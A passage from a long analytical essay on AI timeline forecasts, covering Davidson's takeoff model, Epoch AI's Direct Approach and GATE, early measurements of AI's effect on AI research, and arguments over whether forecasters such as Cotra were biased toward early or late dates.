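| 10³³ | 3 orders of magnitude | 2043 | 2038 |
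| 10³⁶ | 4 orders of magnitude | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 orders of magnitude | 2062 | 2050 |

Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to help from AI that falls short of AGI, and about two to faster growth in spending. A wider gap between the compute needed for useful AI and for AGI makes takeoff slower. But if the compute needed for AGI is held fixed, a wider gap also brings AGI sooner, because useful AI then needs less compute, arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research.

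Another reason for earlier dates is that AI can often make up for a smaller training run by doing more computation on each task. Davidson calculated that by the time anyone could train AGI, there would be enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies of it. Letting weaker systems use some of that power brought his best-guess date forward by about five years.

### Measurements of AI's effect on AI research

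When Davidson wrote his report, estimates of AI's effect on AI research were almost entirely guesswork. AI companies have since started to measure that effect. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

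In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One recent model had scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

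These findings differ, but they can both be true. OpenAI's 46% measures how often agents finish a certain kind of task, while DeepMind's index measures how fast the resulting AI improves. If 46% were the fraction f in Davidson's formula, research output should have risen by a factor of roughly 2 to 6. But f is a share of all research work, including projects that last months and decisions about what to try, while the OpenAI figure covers only tasks of a few hours that someone had already defined and chosen to give to an agent. Even saving a lot of labour might do little for progress if researchers are waiting for computers to run their experiments, a bottleneck that Davidson included.

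DeepMind's own position, or at least its wording, seems to have shifted. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker sense than AI doing the research alone. An executive's remark is also weaker evidence than a measured trend.

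AI still does poorly when it has to come up with the research idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test used only one paper, so this percentage is not a general measure of research ability. Together, the results support Davidson's assumption that AI would automate some research tasks well before others, but they do not yet show how much faster the whole field is moving.

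### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated the compute needed for TAI without using biology. They started from a scaling law, an equation fitted to the results of many training runs, which predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from. They used the one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

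L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because human writing is never fully predictable. A and B are constants, and the exponents α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28. Because the exponents are small, halving the excess error, L − E, takes about 8 times as many parameters and 12 times as much data, or roughly 90 times the compute.

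The excess error also determines how easily a judge can tell the model's writing from a person's. An ideal judge, who knew exactly how likely the model and a human were to write each token, would gain a little evidence from each token. If the excess error halves, the judge needs about twice as much text to be equally sure. Barnett and Besiroglu could therefore take a performance standard, such as how much text an expert must read before they can tell it from real science, and convert it into an amount of training compute. They chose scientific writing because AI that could produce research indistinguishable from human research would probably be transformative.

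By default, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* requires AI writing good enough that a human expert would need between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens to distinguish it from human writing. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. The model also assumes that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, so in the middle of the range, at about 21,000 tokens, the AI's writing has to fool an ideal judge for about 400 tokens. Both the range and the factor of 53 came from polls of Epoch's staff, and Epoch described the factor as perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

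Epoch treated the resulting requirement as a soft upper bound, since automating reasoning may take less compute than imitating human text so closely. It therefore cut each estimate's distance above 10²⁵ FLOP by two-sevenths on a logarithmic scale. A requirement of 10³² FLOP, for example, becomes 10³⁰.

The rest of the model is much like Cotra's. For 2023, Epoch assumed that the largest training run cost $61 million and that a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch expected algorithms to improve much faster than Cotra had. It started from a study of image recognition in which efficiency rose by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months. That is a 10,000-fold gain over ten years, compared with 16-fold if the compute halves every 2.5 years. Epoch then adjusted the rate using another staff poll, because progress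 towards TAI might be faster or slower than in image recognition.

With the 2023 default inputs, the median year for TAI was 2036 and the chance of TAI by 2050 was 70%, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post on the EA Forum. Epoch revised its assumptions about spending and algorithms that October, and the last version of the model gives a median of 2029 and an 85% chance by 2050. These figures assume that the trends continue and that the scaling law holds far beyond the runs from which researchers derived it. Epoch warned that they were not its authors' considered views on when TAI would arrive.

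### GATE and the decision to invest

Neither Davidson's model nor the Direct Approach explains why anyone would pay for the enormous training runs it predicts. Davidson called this a significant weakness of his report. Once investors in his model recognize AI's economic potential, spending grows at a rate he chose, whether or not they profit. AI companies that couldn't capture enough of the value they created might be unable to raise the money for much larger runs.

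Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates investment in AI instead of taking it as an input, which is what "endogenous" means here. Spending on AI depends on the economic returns, which depend on how much work AI automates. GATE also includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly, so even a very profitable technology can't attract unlimited investment immediately. Epoch built it mainly to explore how automation would affect the economy under different assumptions, and made an interactive version where people can try their own.

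GATE and Davidson's model both estimate how much compute AGI needs using the same method as biological anchors, as the AI Futures Project points out in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). If that estimate is wrong, better economic modeling can't correct it.

### How far the later models are separate evidence

| Model | Compute requirement | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
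| Davidson's takeoff model | Cotra's distribution, with small changes | Adds AI's help and faster spending, but keeps Cotra's slow software progress as the starting rate |
| Direct Approach | New estimate from a scaling law and staff judgement | Same three trends as Cotra, with newer data |
| GATE | Same method as biological anchors | Calculates investment from economic returns |

Davidson changed Cotra's distribution in only two ways. He raised the requirement tenfold, because AGI as he defined it is more demanding than TAI, and reduced the chance that the requirement would exceed all the computation in evolution from 10% to 4%. His median of 2043 is therefore no evidence that Cotra's requirement was right. When he tried a distribution with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP, five orders of magnitude lower, the median date moved to 2033, a change as large as the combined effect of everything he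 had added to Cotra's model.

The Direct Approach is a better check, since someone who thinks brains are irrelevant to AI could still accept its scaling law. But it isn't fully independent, because Barnett and Besiroglu kept the idea of a compute requirement that better algorithms reduce over time, and much of their estimate rests on the opinions of a small staff. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* departs further from Cotra's approach, because it extrapolates METR's time horizons.

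*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some of Epoch's default inputs with forecasts from the XPT. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of TAI by 2070, but superforecasters gave 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly. With the subject experts' inputs, it gave 65%, compared with the experts' direct answer of 16%. Some of the difference may come from the inputs left at Epoch's defaults, or from participants not working out what their own forecasts implied. Participants may also have doubted an assumption that the Direct Approach shares with Cotra's and Davidson's models, that enough effective compute is all it takes to produce TAI.

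## The case that the models were biased toward early dates

The charge that forecasters built an existing belief in early AI into their models doesn't require anyone to have lied. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. People who already think AI is near are more likely than others to take up forecasting it, and to stay in the field.
2. The people who hire and fund them agree with them, so forecasters who expect AI soon find it easier to get jobs and grants.
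3. They publish without review by outsiders who could reject the work, and they cite one another. Mistakes that favour early dates therefore survive, and the forecasters' agreement looks like independent confirmation.
4. The models have inputs that no data can settle, and the authors chose values that fitted what they already believed.

If all four premises are true, the models' dates are probably earlier than the evidence justifies. The argument needs the last premise because a biased community could still produce an accurate model if the bias didn't affect the model's inputs or structure.

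No single critic makes the whole argument, and several who contributed to it were writing about how dangerous AI is, not when it will arrive. AI could arrive in five years and be harmless, so a community that exaggerates the danger may still have its dates right.

### Who takes up forecasting

In January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing arguments about AGI, while no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments. His colleagues in the forecasting group Samotsvety compared this to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it, so a fair-minded reader may think the believers have an answer to everything. A neuroscientist or machine-learning engineer who finds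 the case for AI risk absurd usually goes back to work. Any objections they gave on the spot would probably be weak, and the community would have replies ready. Their case might be much stronger after years of work, but they have little reason to do that work.

The same imbalance can lead newcomers to agree with the believers. Each newcomer raises a different objection and meets someone who can answer it, so the believers win every argument even though nobody has weighed all the objections together.

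Sempere mainly attacked very high estimates of existential risk, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, but he applied part of the argument to timelines. He noticed that people who move to the Bay Area often become more worried about AI. He suspected that community leaders there treated arguments for short timelines as the rational ones, and that this gave people a social reason to be persuaded. He also warned that he was largely reacting to the rationalist circles of 2016 to 2019, whose views perhaps nobody still held.

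A view can be true even if people have put more effort into defending it than into criticising it. As a Samotsvety forecaster pointed out, defenders of evolution were right, and they too built up a stock of replies to creationists. Academics also earn credit by showing what current AI methods can't do, so they produce sceptical research even without a sceptical community.

Testing the premise of self-selection would require comparing what forecasters believed before they entered the field with what similar researchers who stayed out believed at the time. If the two groups expected AI at about the same date, self-selection can't explain the early forecasts. The suspicion about the Bay Area could be tested by comparing people who move there with people who read the same arguments elsewhere. If the arguments themselves persuade people, both groups should change their minds by about the same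 amount.

### Money and hiring

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), a year before Cotra's report, that near-term predictions attract money. In 2009, for example, the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulated human brain within ten years. His Human Brain Project won €1.3 billion from the European Union and missed the date. Fear of a rival can also attract money. When Japan launched a large AI project in 1982, some American computer scientists exaggerated the threat to get more funding from their own government, as colleagues later admitted in private. Despite the title, Taylor blamed motivated reasoning and did not think that most people who predicted AI soon were consciously lying.

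Taylor's examples are mostly of people promoting their own technology, whereas most of the well-known timeline models come from nonprofits with no product to sell. But nonprofits have incentives too, because an institute that studies a danger is worth more to donors if they believe the danger is urgent.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics (Part 1)*, described how such incentives could work without anyone trying to please a funder. Grants draw researchers to a subject they might not have chosen, and give it prestige by funding university institutes and large prizes. Funders also reward work that resonates with them, so published opinions move closer to theirs. Thorstad presented this account as a sketch that he would defend later, and it concerns effective altruism in general. His other series, summarised in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, criticises estimates of danger,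 including those in Carlsmith's later report on power-seeking AI.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) found that researchers on human extinction were concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the Bay Area and depended heavily on a few very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants on risks from AI by December 2021. Both worked in the field, and Cremer's institute had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy. They later said that senior scholars had tried to stop them from publishing for fear of offending funders, though they didn't know whether the fear was justified. One leading effective altruist responded by offering to fund more criticism of the same kind.

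None of this shows that funders wanted early dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that when Open Philanthropy's leaders disagreed with Cotra's thirty-year median, they generally thought it was too short. If so, an employee who wanted to please them would have chosen later dates. The claim that funders wanted early dates would be stronger if applicants with early dates won grants more often than equally qualified applicants with late ones, or if grantees' dates moved towards the funder's after they received the money.

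### Publication and criticism

In academic publishing, anonymous experts can reject a paper or demand changes. Effective altruists often publish through blogs, forums and foundation reports instead. Thorstad argued that when they do commission reviews, the reviewers often share their outlook and cannot block publication. Effective altruist publications also tend to cite other work from the same circle, which can create a false sense of consensus. In May 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum post *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review* was still urging the movement to get outside reviews.

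The description fits Cotra's report fairly well. David Roodman objected in his review to averaging rival hypotheses, but Cotra was free to keep doing it, and did. On the other hand, the report's reviews are in a public folder, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, while journals rarely publish theirs. Journals are also slow, and a forecast that waited a year for approval might be out of date when it appeared. Informal criticism can work faster. After an outside blogger found problems in *AI 2027*'s timeline model, Eli Lifland said he would change it. But the blogger's corrections reached far fewer people than the scenario, which had been in the New York Times.

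Taylor also complained that the field discourages the most basic kind of criticism. When the psychologist Gary Marcus said that deep learning could not reason, prominent researchers objected that he had no solution of his own, but didn't dispute the claim. By that standard, a critic can't say that no known method will produce AGI without proposing another that might.

Taylor also worried about secrecy. One organisation claimed that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but would not give many of its reasons, because publishing them might speed up AI. Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI don't have this problem, because they published their inputs. The worry applies more to the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, which relied on METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, though METR's staff had seen the evidence.

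Citation within a small group can also make a few opinions look like many. In a 2024 survey of forecasts, Convergence Analysis found that most recent median dates for TAI fell within the next 10 to 40 years. It warned that deference might explain part of this agreement and that it was extremely hard to tell which forecasts were independent, but it did not think the problem seriously undermined the forecasts.

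Copying can spread mistakes that make the dates too late as well as mistakes that make them too early. Davidson took over Cotra's assumption that relevant software would improve slowly, which made his dates later. The argument for bias therefore needs evidence that the surviving mistakes mostly favour early dates. Independent experts could test this by reviewing the models and correcting the mistakes they found. If the corrections moved the dates later about as often as earlier, weak review would explain why the forecasts are unreliable but not why they are early.

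### From belief to numbers

A 2025 LessWrong post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, states the fourth premise explicitly. It claims that many people believe in AI before 2030 and want a straight line on a graph to justify the belief, which METR's time-horizon trend gave them. Its main target was *AI 2027*, though at least two of the scenario's authors objected that their forecast didn't rest mainly on METR's trend. In 2026 the critic added a note saying "It looks like I was wrong!" Because people can be right for bad reasons, this concession doesn't show how the believers had reached their view.

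In December 2025, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* accused effective altruists of accepting predictions of doom based on "fake graphs and gut intuition". It pointed out that forecasters kept postponing their dates. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, had moved its AGI estimate from 2030 to 2033 within a year. People who repeatedly postpone a date without questioning their reasons may be protecting a belief from the evidence. But the AI Futures Project's next update brought its dates forward, and opened with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" This undermines the complaint about endless postponement, although forecasters who respond to news can still start from a biased estimate.

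The same critic cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question was about the method rather than the date, and a commenter replied that "unlikely" could still mean more than a 10% chance. By 2026, *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argued that sceptics could no longer dismiss short or medium timelines as speculation. Yarrow Bouchard answered in May that AI's growing revenue could equally reflect an investment bubble, or useful products that would never become AGI. The two sides disagree about what the evidence means, and either could be right regardless of how the modelers formed their views.

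Cremer and Kemp argue that numbers in risk research can make a subjective judgement look scientific, and that the field tends to treat technological progress as almost unstoppable, even though governments have sometimes stopped it. A 1976 treaty, for example, seems to have curtailed research on weather modification as a weapon. Both points also apply to timelines. A timeline model that leaves out deliberate restraint will give earlier dates than one that includes it. The AI Futures Project openly states that its forecast assumes no such restraint, but people who quote only the date leave out this condition, which makes the forecast sound earlier than intended.

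The clearest evidence for the fourth premise would be a pattern in the judgement calls. If an author who expected AI soon had repeatedly chosen values that gave an earlier date, without good reasons, bias would be the natural explanation. Cotra's choices don't all fit that pattern. Her assumption about chip prices made the date earlier, but her assumption about algorithms made it several years later. Her mixed record doesn't show that other authors were unbiased, and the test works only if someone knows what the author believed before choosing the numbers.

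### Pressure toward late dates

The usual reply to these critics is that social pressure in the wider world favours late dates, which sound sober. Someone who says that AI will soon transform everything risks sounding like a crank. When Taylor wrote in 2019, leading researchers such as Yann LeCun were publicly saying that AGI was far off. Many of them remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after AI failed to deliver what had been promised, and they didn't want hype to cause another. Taylor had quoted Zachary Lipton, an AI professor, criticising Marcus. Lipton complained that the quotation lacked context and said he was considerably more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was.

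If outsiders are biased toward late dates, critics can't show that the forecasters are too early just by pointing out that they expect AI sooner than other people do. The reply weakens any test of the first premise that treats outside opinion as neutral. It also complicates the third premise, because outside reviewers might be biased too. Taylor conceded that the social argument depended partly on a technical judgement, and would have written a very different post, or none, if the technical case for AI soon had seemed sound. Six years later, a commenter who had also been sceptical wrote that the people who called AI underrated in 2019 had been right about the direction.

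The reply doesn't address the claims that funders favour people who agree with them and that authors choose inputs to fit their beliefs. A physicist's fear of looking foolish doesn't correct a number that a forecaster in Berkeley chose. The two pressures can offset each other only in someone who feels both, such as a researcher whose friends expect AI soon but whose report has to persuade people who don't.

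## The case that the models were biased toward late dates

Cotra's report also drew fierce criticism from people who expected AI sooner than she did. Some suspected that Open Philanthropy had chosen a thirty-year timeline because it sounds reasonable to outsiders. Even if the dates were too late, the reasons could be purely technical, so that suspicion needs separate evidence.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors

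Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* in December 2021, as a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but Yudkowsky thought they could not graph the other two, and that not knowing either one was enough to ruin the forecast.

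Cotra used the brain to fill this gap. Yudkowsky objected that brains and computers use computation too differently for us to learn much about one from the other, and he compared this to energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently neurons and chips use electricity. We know much less about how a brain or a future AI uses computation, and Yudkowsky thought the difference there was just as large but that our ignorance kept us from seeing it.

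Yudkowsky also pointed out that AI researchers had often changed their methods. In 1988, when Moravec published *Mind Children*, a programmer would write a chess program and run it without a huge training phase. In 2007, the winning entry in a well-known contest to predict film ratings averaged the output of 107 separate models, because researchers had no standard way to turn much more computation into better results. Nobody in 1988 could have worked out how much computation it would take to train a modern network, and he expected that whoever built AGI would use a method that Cotra couldn't foresee either.

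This was also why he thought her median was too late. Researchers look for ways to reach the next milestone with less computing power and rarely forget what they have learned, so the most efficient method known today probably needs more computing power than the one that will eventually work. Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years. But by Yudkowsky's arithmetic, the same assumption implied that programmers using 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He found this absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. The example is a little unfair, because Cotra considered breakthroughs separately from steady gains, but it shows that a smooth trend can be a poor description of how a new method arrives.

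Yudkowsky suggested that Cotra's model had enough adjustable inputs to produce whatever date sounded reasonable. Its median exactly fitted "Platt's law", the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away.

Yudkowsky has his imaginary Open Philanthropy challenge this argument by asking how he can know the date is too late if the anchors provide no information about it. He concedes the point and splits his criticism into two claims: that the anchors provide very little information, and that Cotra's dates are too late on his own separate view of AI. The first claim doesn't imply that the dates are late, and he supports the second with a general argument about progress, not with a model that anyone could check.

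### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the report didn't assume AI researchers would keep using current methods. Cotra had reasoned that once her route to TAI became affordable, somebody might take it or might already have found a cheaper one. Karnofsky treated her date as a soft upper bound, because unknown new methods would only make TAI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky rejected even the soft upper bound, because he suspected that making the GPT design larger would stop improving it at about the level of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought a design close to GPT would probably work, given enough computing power and a few more decades of new ideas.

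He also answered the energy comparison. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and if it had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought AI had roughly that record with computation. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the anchors on similar grounds four years later, but admitted that the evidence was thin. It came mostly from an eight-page document comparing human inventions with natural ones. Shah wanted more of these comparisons, repeated for inventions from 1950 and 2000, to see whether the gap between human inventions and natural ones stayed constant.

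Platt's law fit the forecasts only loosely. Karnofsky's median was forty years away, and he knew several people who had read the same report and arrived at fifteen or less. A commenter fitted a line to past forecasts and got a wait of more than thirty years, but leaving out forecasts beyond 2100 lowered the median wait to 25. Karnofsky added that if AI arrived between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, people who had said "a few decades" in the late twentieth century would have been about right.

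But the reply also contains the best direct evidence for a late bias. Karnofsky wrote that he and, to a lesser extent, Cotra tended to adjust their dates in a conservative direction for "burden of proof" reasons, rather than use the dates that seemed most reasonable from the report alone. Many people think surprising claims need stronger evidence, so this may not have been an attempt to look respectable, but it would still make the dates later. One commenter objected that the burden of proof should be reversed when people are deciding what to do, because a funder who prepares too late can't make up the lost time. Karnofsky agreed, and said he often acted as though there were only 10 to 15 years left.

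### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo liked Cotra's framework but thought she had overestimated how much compute TAI would need. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he asked whether anyone would have built TAI by the end of 2020 if a "Compute Fairy" had made every computer a trillion times faster in 2016. AI researchers would have only the ideas they really had in those years, but OpenAI could use 10³⁵ FLOP instead of the 10²³ it used for GPT-3.

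Kokotajlo described five projects they might try:

- train a game-playing network as large as a human brain on 30,000 video games
- train a giant language model on the world's text, audio and video, then have many copies of it split up tasks among themselves
- simulate evolution, using selective breeding to make it a million times cheaper than Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP
- design machines by testing huge numbers of variants in detailed simulations
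- simulate a scanned human brain, filling in the unknown details at random. A simulated year would take about 10²⁵ FLOP, so the budget would cover ten billion attempts.

He put the chance that TAI would result at 90%. Cotra's distribution implied about 50%, because its median requirement was roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. He calculated that even 80% would move her median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

The thought experiment makes a hidden judgement easier to argue about, since someone with later dates can say which projects would fail and why, but it doesn't turn the judgement into a measurement. Nobody knew what abilities even 10³⁵ FLOP would make possible, and a reader might give a high probability mainly because the projects are so vivid. Kokotajlo himself showed a milder form of Karnofsky's caution, lowering his unadjusted figure of 99% partly out of deference to people who disagreed.

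Kokotajlo later recalled in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that when he set every input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he believed, the median was about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, the modeler's intuition must come first.

### Hobbhahn's re-run

Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed several of Cotra's inputs two years after her report and ran the model again. He published a best guess and a more aggressive version:

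| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Computation the AI needs, relative to a brain | 10 times | About a third | A tenth |
| Weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% | 56% |
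| Weight on the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Median date | About 2052 | About 2036 | About 2032 |

Hobbhahn said he had collected his disagreements before seeing where they led, and would have argued for later dates if they had pointed that way. He expected computation to get cheaper more slowly than Cotra had, which made the date in his best guess later, but most of his other changes made it earlier. He cautiously put his own median at 2041 to allow for wars, pandemics and other things the model left out. By December 2023 he thought even the aggressive version gave too late a date, and his own median had moved to 2030 or earlier.

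Hobbhahn's re-run is the most useful of the three criticisms, because it replaces numbers that others can check. Yudkowsky had argued that no such correction could save the method. Hobbhahn was right to assume faster algorithmic progress, as Astral Codex Ten notes, although he had two more years of data than Cotra. He also thought the model was too sure of itself, because it used a single value for each rate of progress instead of a range. But the weights and the comparison with the brain remained matters of opinion, so his earlier median date doesn't prove that Cotra's was biased.

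### What Open Philanthropy believed and funded

Yudkowsky turned to Open Philanthropy itself in December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He believed that the organisation had let a median timeline of about thirty years control its funding, and had promoted that timeline at the expense of better views. He recalled its staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented the organisation's outlook and that MIRI should expect grant decisions to rest on views like hers. He asked insiders to correct him with evidence from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which early dates sounded much less eccentric. He wanted to know whether people with earlier dates had controlled substantial grants, or whether the organisation had put its reputation behind such dates, not just whether it had tolerated dissent.

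He didn't accuse anyone of lying. In a reply to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, he called the staff "very earnest people" who had failed to keep the approval of funders and friends from shaping their beliefs.

Shah, who had once worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed with part of this. Shah wrote that a median of thirty years was fair if one had to attribute a single view to the organisation in about 2020, but didn't think the organisation had set out to promote that view. Its staff published reports so that others could argue with them, and the reports reached different conclusions. Davidson's takeoff model, for example, gave earlier dates than Cotra's.

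Davidson's report came out two months after ChatGPT, but Shah thought its main argument must have existed well before ChatGPT, because such reports usually took more than a year. Someone who had worked on the model's engineering confirmed this, saying that Davidson had a working spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT appeared. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was paying for a forecast of earlier dates before public opinion changed. It is weaker evidence against the cynical view that Open Philanthropy waited to promote early dates until they were respectable, since the public hadn't seen the report yet.

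Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, challenged the claim about funding. Many of the staff thought they could do more good in scenarios where AI came early or was especially dangerous, and Shlegeris had the impression that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at those scenarios. A funder can sensibly do this even if it thinks a later date is more likely. As an example, Shlegeris cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky put the chance of TAI by 2036 above 10% and said this affected how highly Open Philanthropy would prioritise AI.

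Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, also joined the discussion. In that role he had spent a lot of time asking what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He accepted that his old dates might count as bad, since he had come to think TAI more likely than not by about 2031, and he credited Kokotajlo with having been closer to the truth. But he denied that a better forecast would have led to better grants. People with the shortest timelines had mostly wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, which he still thought would have been a mistake.

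These are the recollections of people with reputations at stake, and Shlegeris admitted that he had given evidence for only some of the claims. A breakdown of past grants by the scenario they were meant for would be a much better test, but nobody produced one. Still, Karnofsky's 2016 post is hard to reconcile with the idea that a thirty-year median determined the funding. Yudkowsky answered that people who receive money "just in case" AI comes soon tend to write papers that do more harm than good. That may be true, but it is a complaint about the quality of the work rather than about which dates the grants were based on. He also cited Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, whose prizes, he said, all went to critics arguing for later dates or lower risk.

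His claim about Oxford held up less well. The philosopher Toby Ord had kept the results of a 2017 exercise in which eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Ord reported that their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, remembered close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff who expected AI within 10 to 20 years. He had the impression that people around the organisation generally expected it sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

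These memories count against the charge that late dates dominated, but they also suggest that the best-known public forecast was later than many private ones. Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but wouldn't say so in public, for fear of persuading others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. If such secrecy was common, the public record would make the community's dates look later than they were, even if nobody cared about seeming respectable.

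### How the charge holds up

The critics' central technical claim was that Cotra's median was too late. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky both said so in 2021, before ChatGPT, and by 2026 few people in the debate still defended the 2050s. A partial exception is Matthew Barnett, a co-author of Epoch AI's Direct Approach. In December 2025, Barnett pointed out that Cotra's definition of TAI requires economic growth of 20% to 30% a year, and still put the median for that at about 2045. AI that does most research and programming could arrive well before such growth, so Cotra's date could be less wrong than it looks.

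Yudkowsky was less successful in explaining why the date was wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had assumed a gain of roughly 30% a year. She could have corrected that number without changing her framework. According to the same post, no change of method since 2020 has been as radical as the ones Yudkowsky had in mind. The nearest candidate came in 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computation while answering, and whether that counts depends on how big a change he meant. He had also argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought because either current methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones. The first half of that argument has held up well so far.

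His own forecasts are hard to score. In 1999, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for AI that improves itself to superintelligence. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 2030, though Astral Codex Ten describes it as not totally serious. The 2021 dialogue says that if AGI comes from methods as inefficient as those of 2021, it will probably arrive before "say 2040(???)". It also predicts that the GPT design will level off near GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but developers changed training methods as well as model size, so this progress doesn't cleanly test the prediction.

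A commenter on the 2025 post inferred from Yudkowsky's half-joking remarks that his median for AI capable of killing everyone had been 2028 to 2030. If so, his forecast would beat Cotra's if such AI came before 2037 and lose if it came later. Yudkowsky replied that he had said "I don't know", and had added that her dates were too late only because people demanded a direction. "I don't know" may well have been the wisest answer in 2021, but someone who gives it can claim only limited credit when an explicit forecast turns out to be wrong. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* goes further, arguing from his early writings that dramatic and confident beliefs about technology had guided his work at every stage, and that his record was worse than its author had realised. Kokotajlo provides better support for the claim that the models were biased toward late dates, because he put a probability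 on a stated question and explained how that probability changed the date.

The evidence about motives is weaker. The remark about Platt's law dates from 2021, but Yudkowsky made his detailed accusation about funding only after events had made the thirty-year median look bad. Karnofsky's admission shows that he and Cotra leaned towards later dates, and Cotra did assume a slower rate of algorithmic progress than the measured one. But she gave a technical reason, and nothing in the exchange shows that she chose the number to please anyone.

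Some critics call Open Philanthropy's dates too early and others call them too late, but that doesn't show it got the balance right, because one group may be wrong. The groups also judge the dates against different expectations. Cotra's median was earlier than most academics expected and later than many of her colleagues' friends expected. Karnofsky may have felt pressure in both directions, since he worked among people who expected AI soon but adjusted his own dates for the sceptics.

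The second group counts against the simplest version of the early-bias charge. If the community had just wanted early dates, its largest funder would hardly have become known for a forecast whose median so many members thought too late. But Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn belonged to the same circles, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with roots in effective altruism, had commissioned Kokotajlo's work. A sceptic like Sempere could see their view that 2050 was too late as one more sign of what those circles already believed.

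## The case that a model's origin does not settle its validity

Critics who call the dates too early and critics who call them too late both explain the forecasts by looking at the forecasters. Defenders of the models reply that neither explanation, even if true, would show that a date is wrong. They are right, but a forecast's origin can still bear on how much a reader should trust it.

### The genetic fallacy

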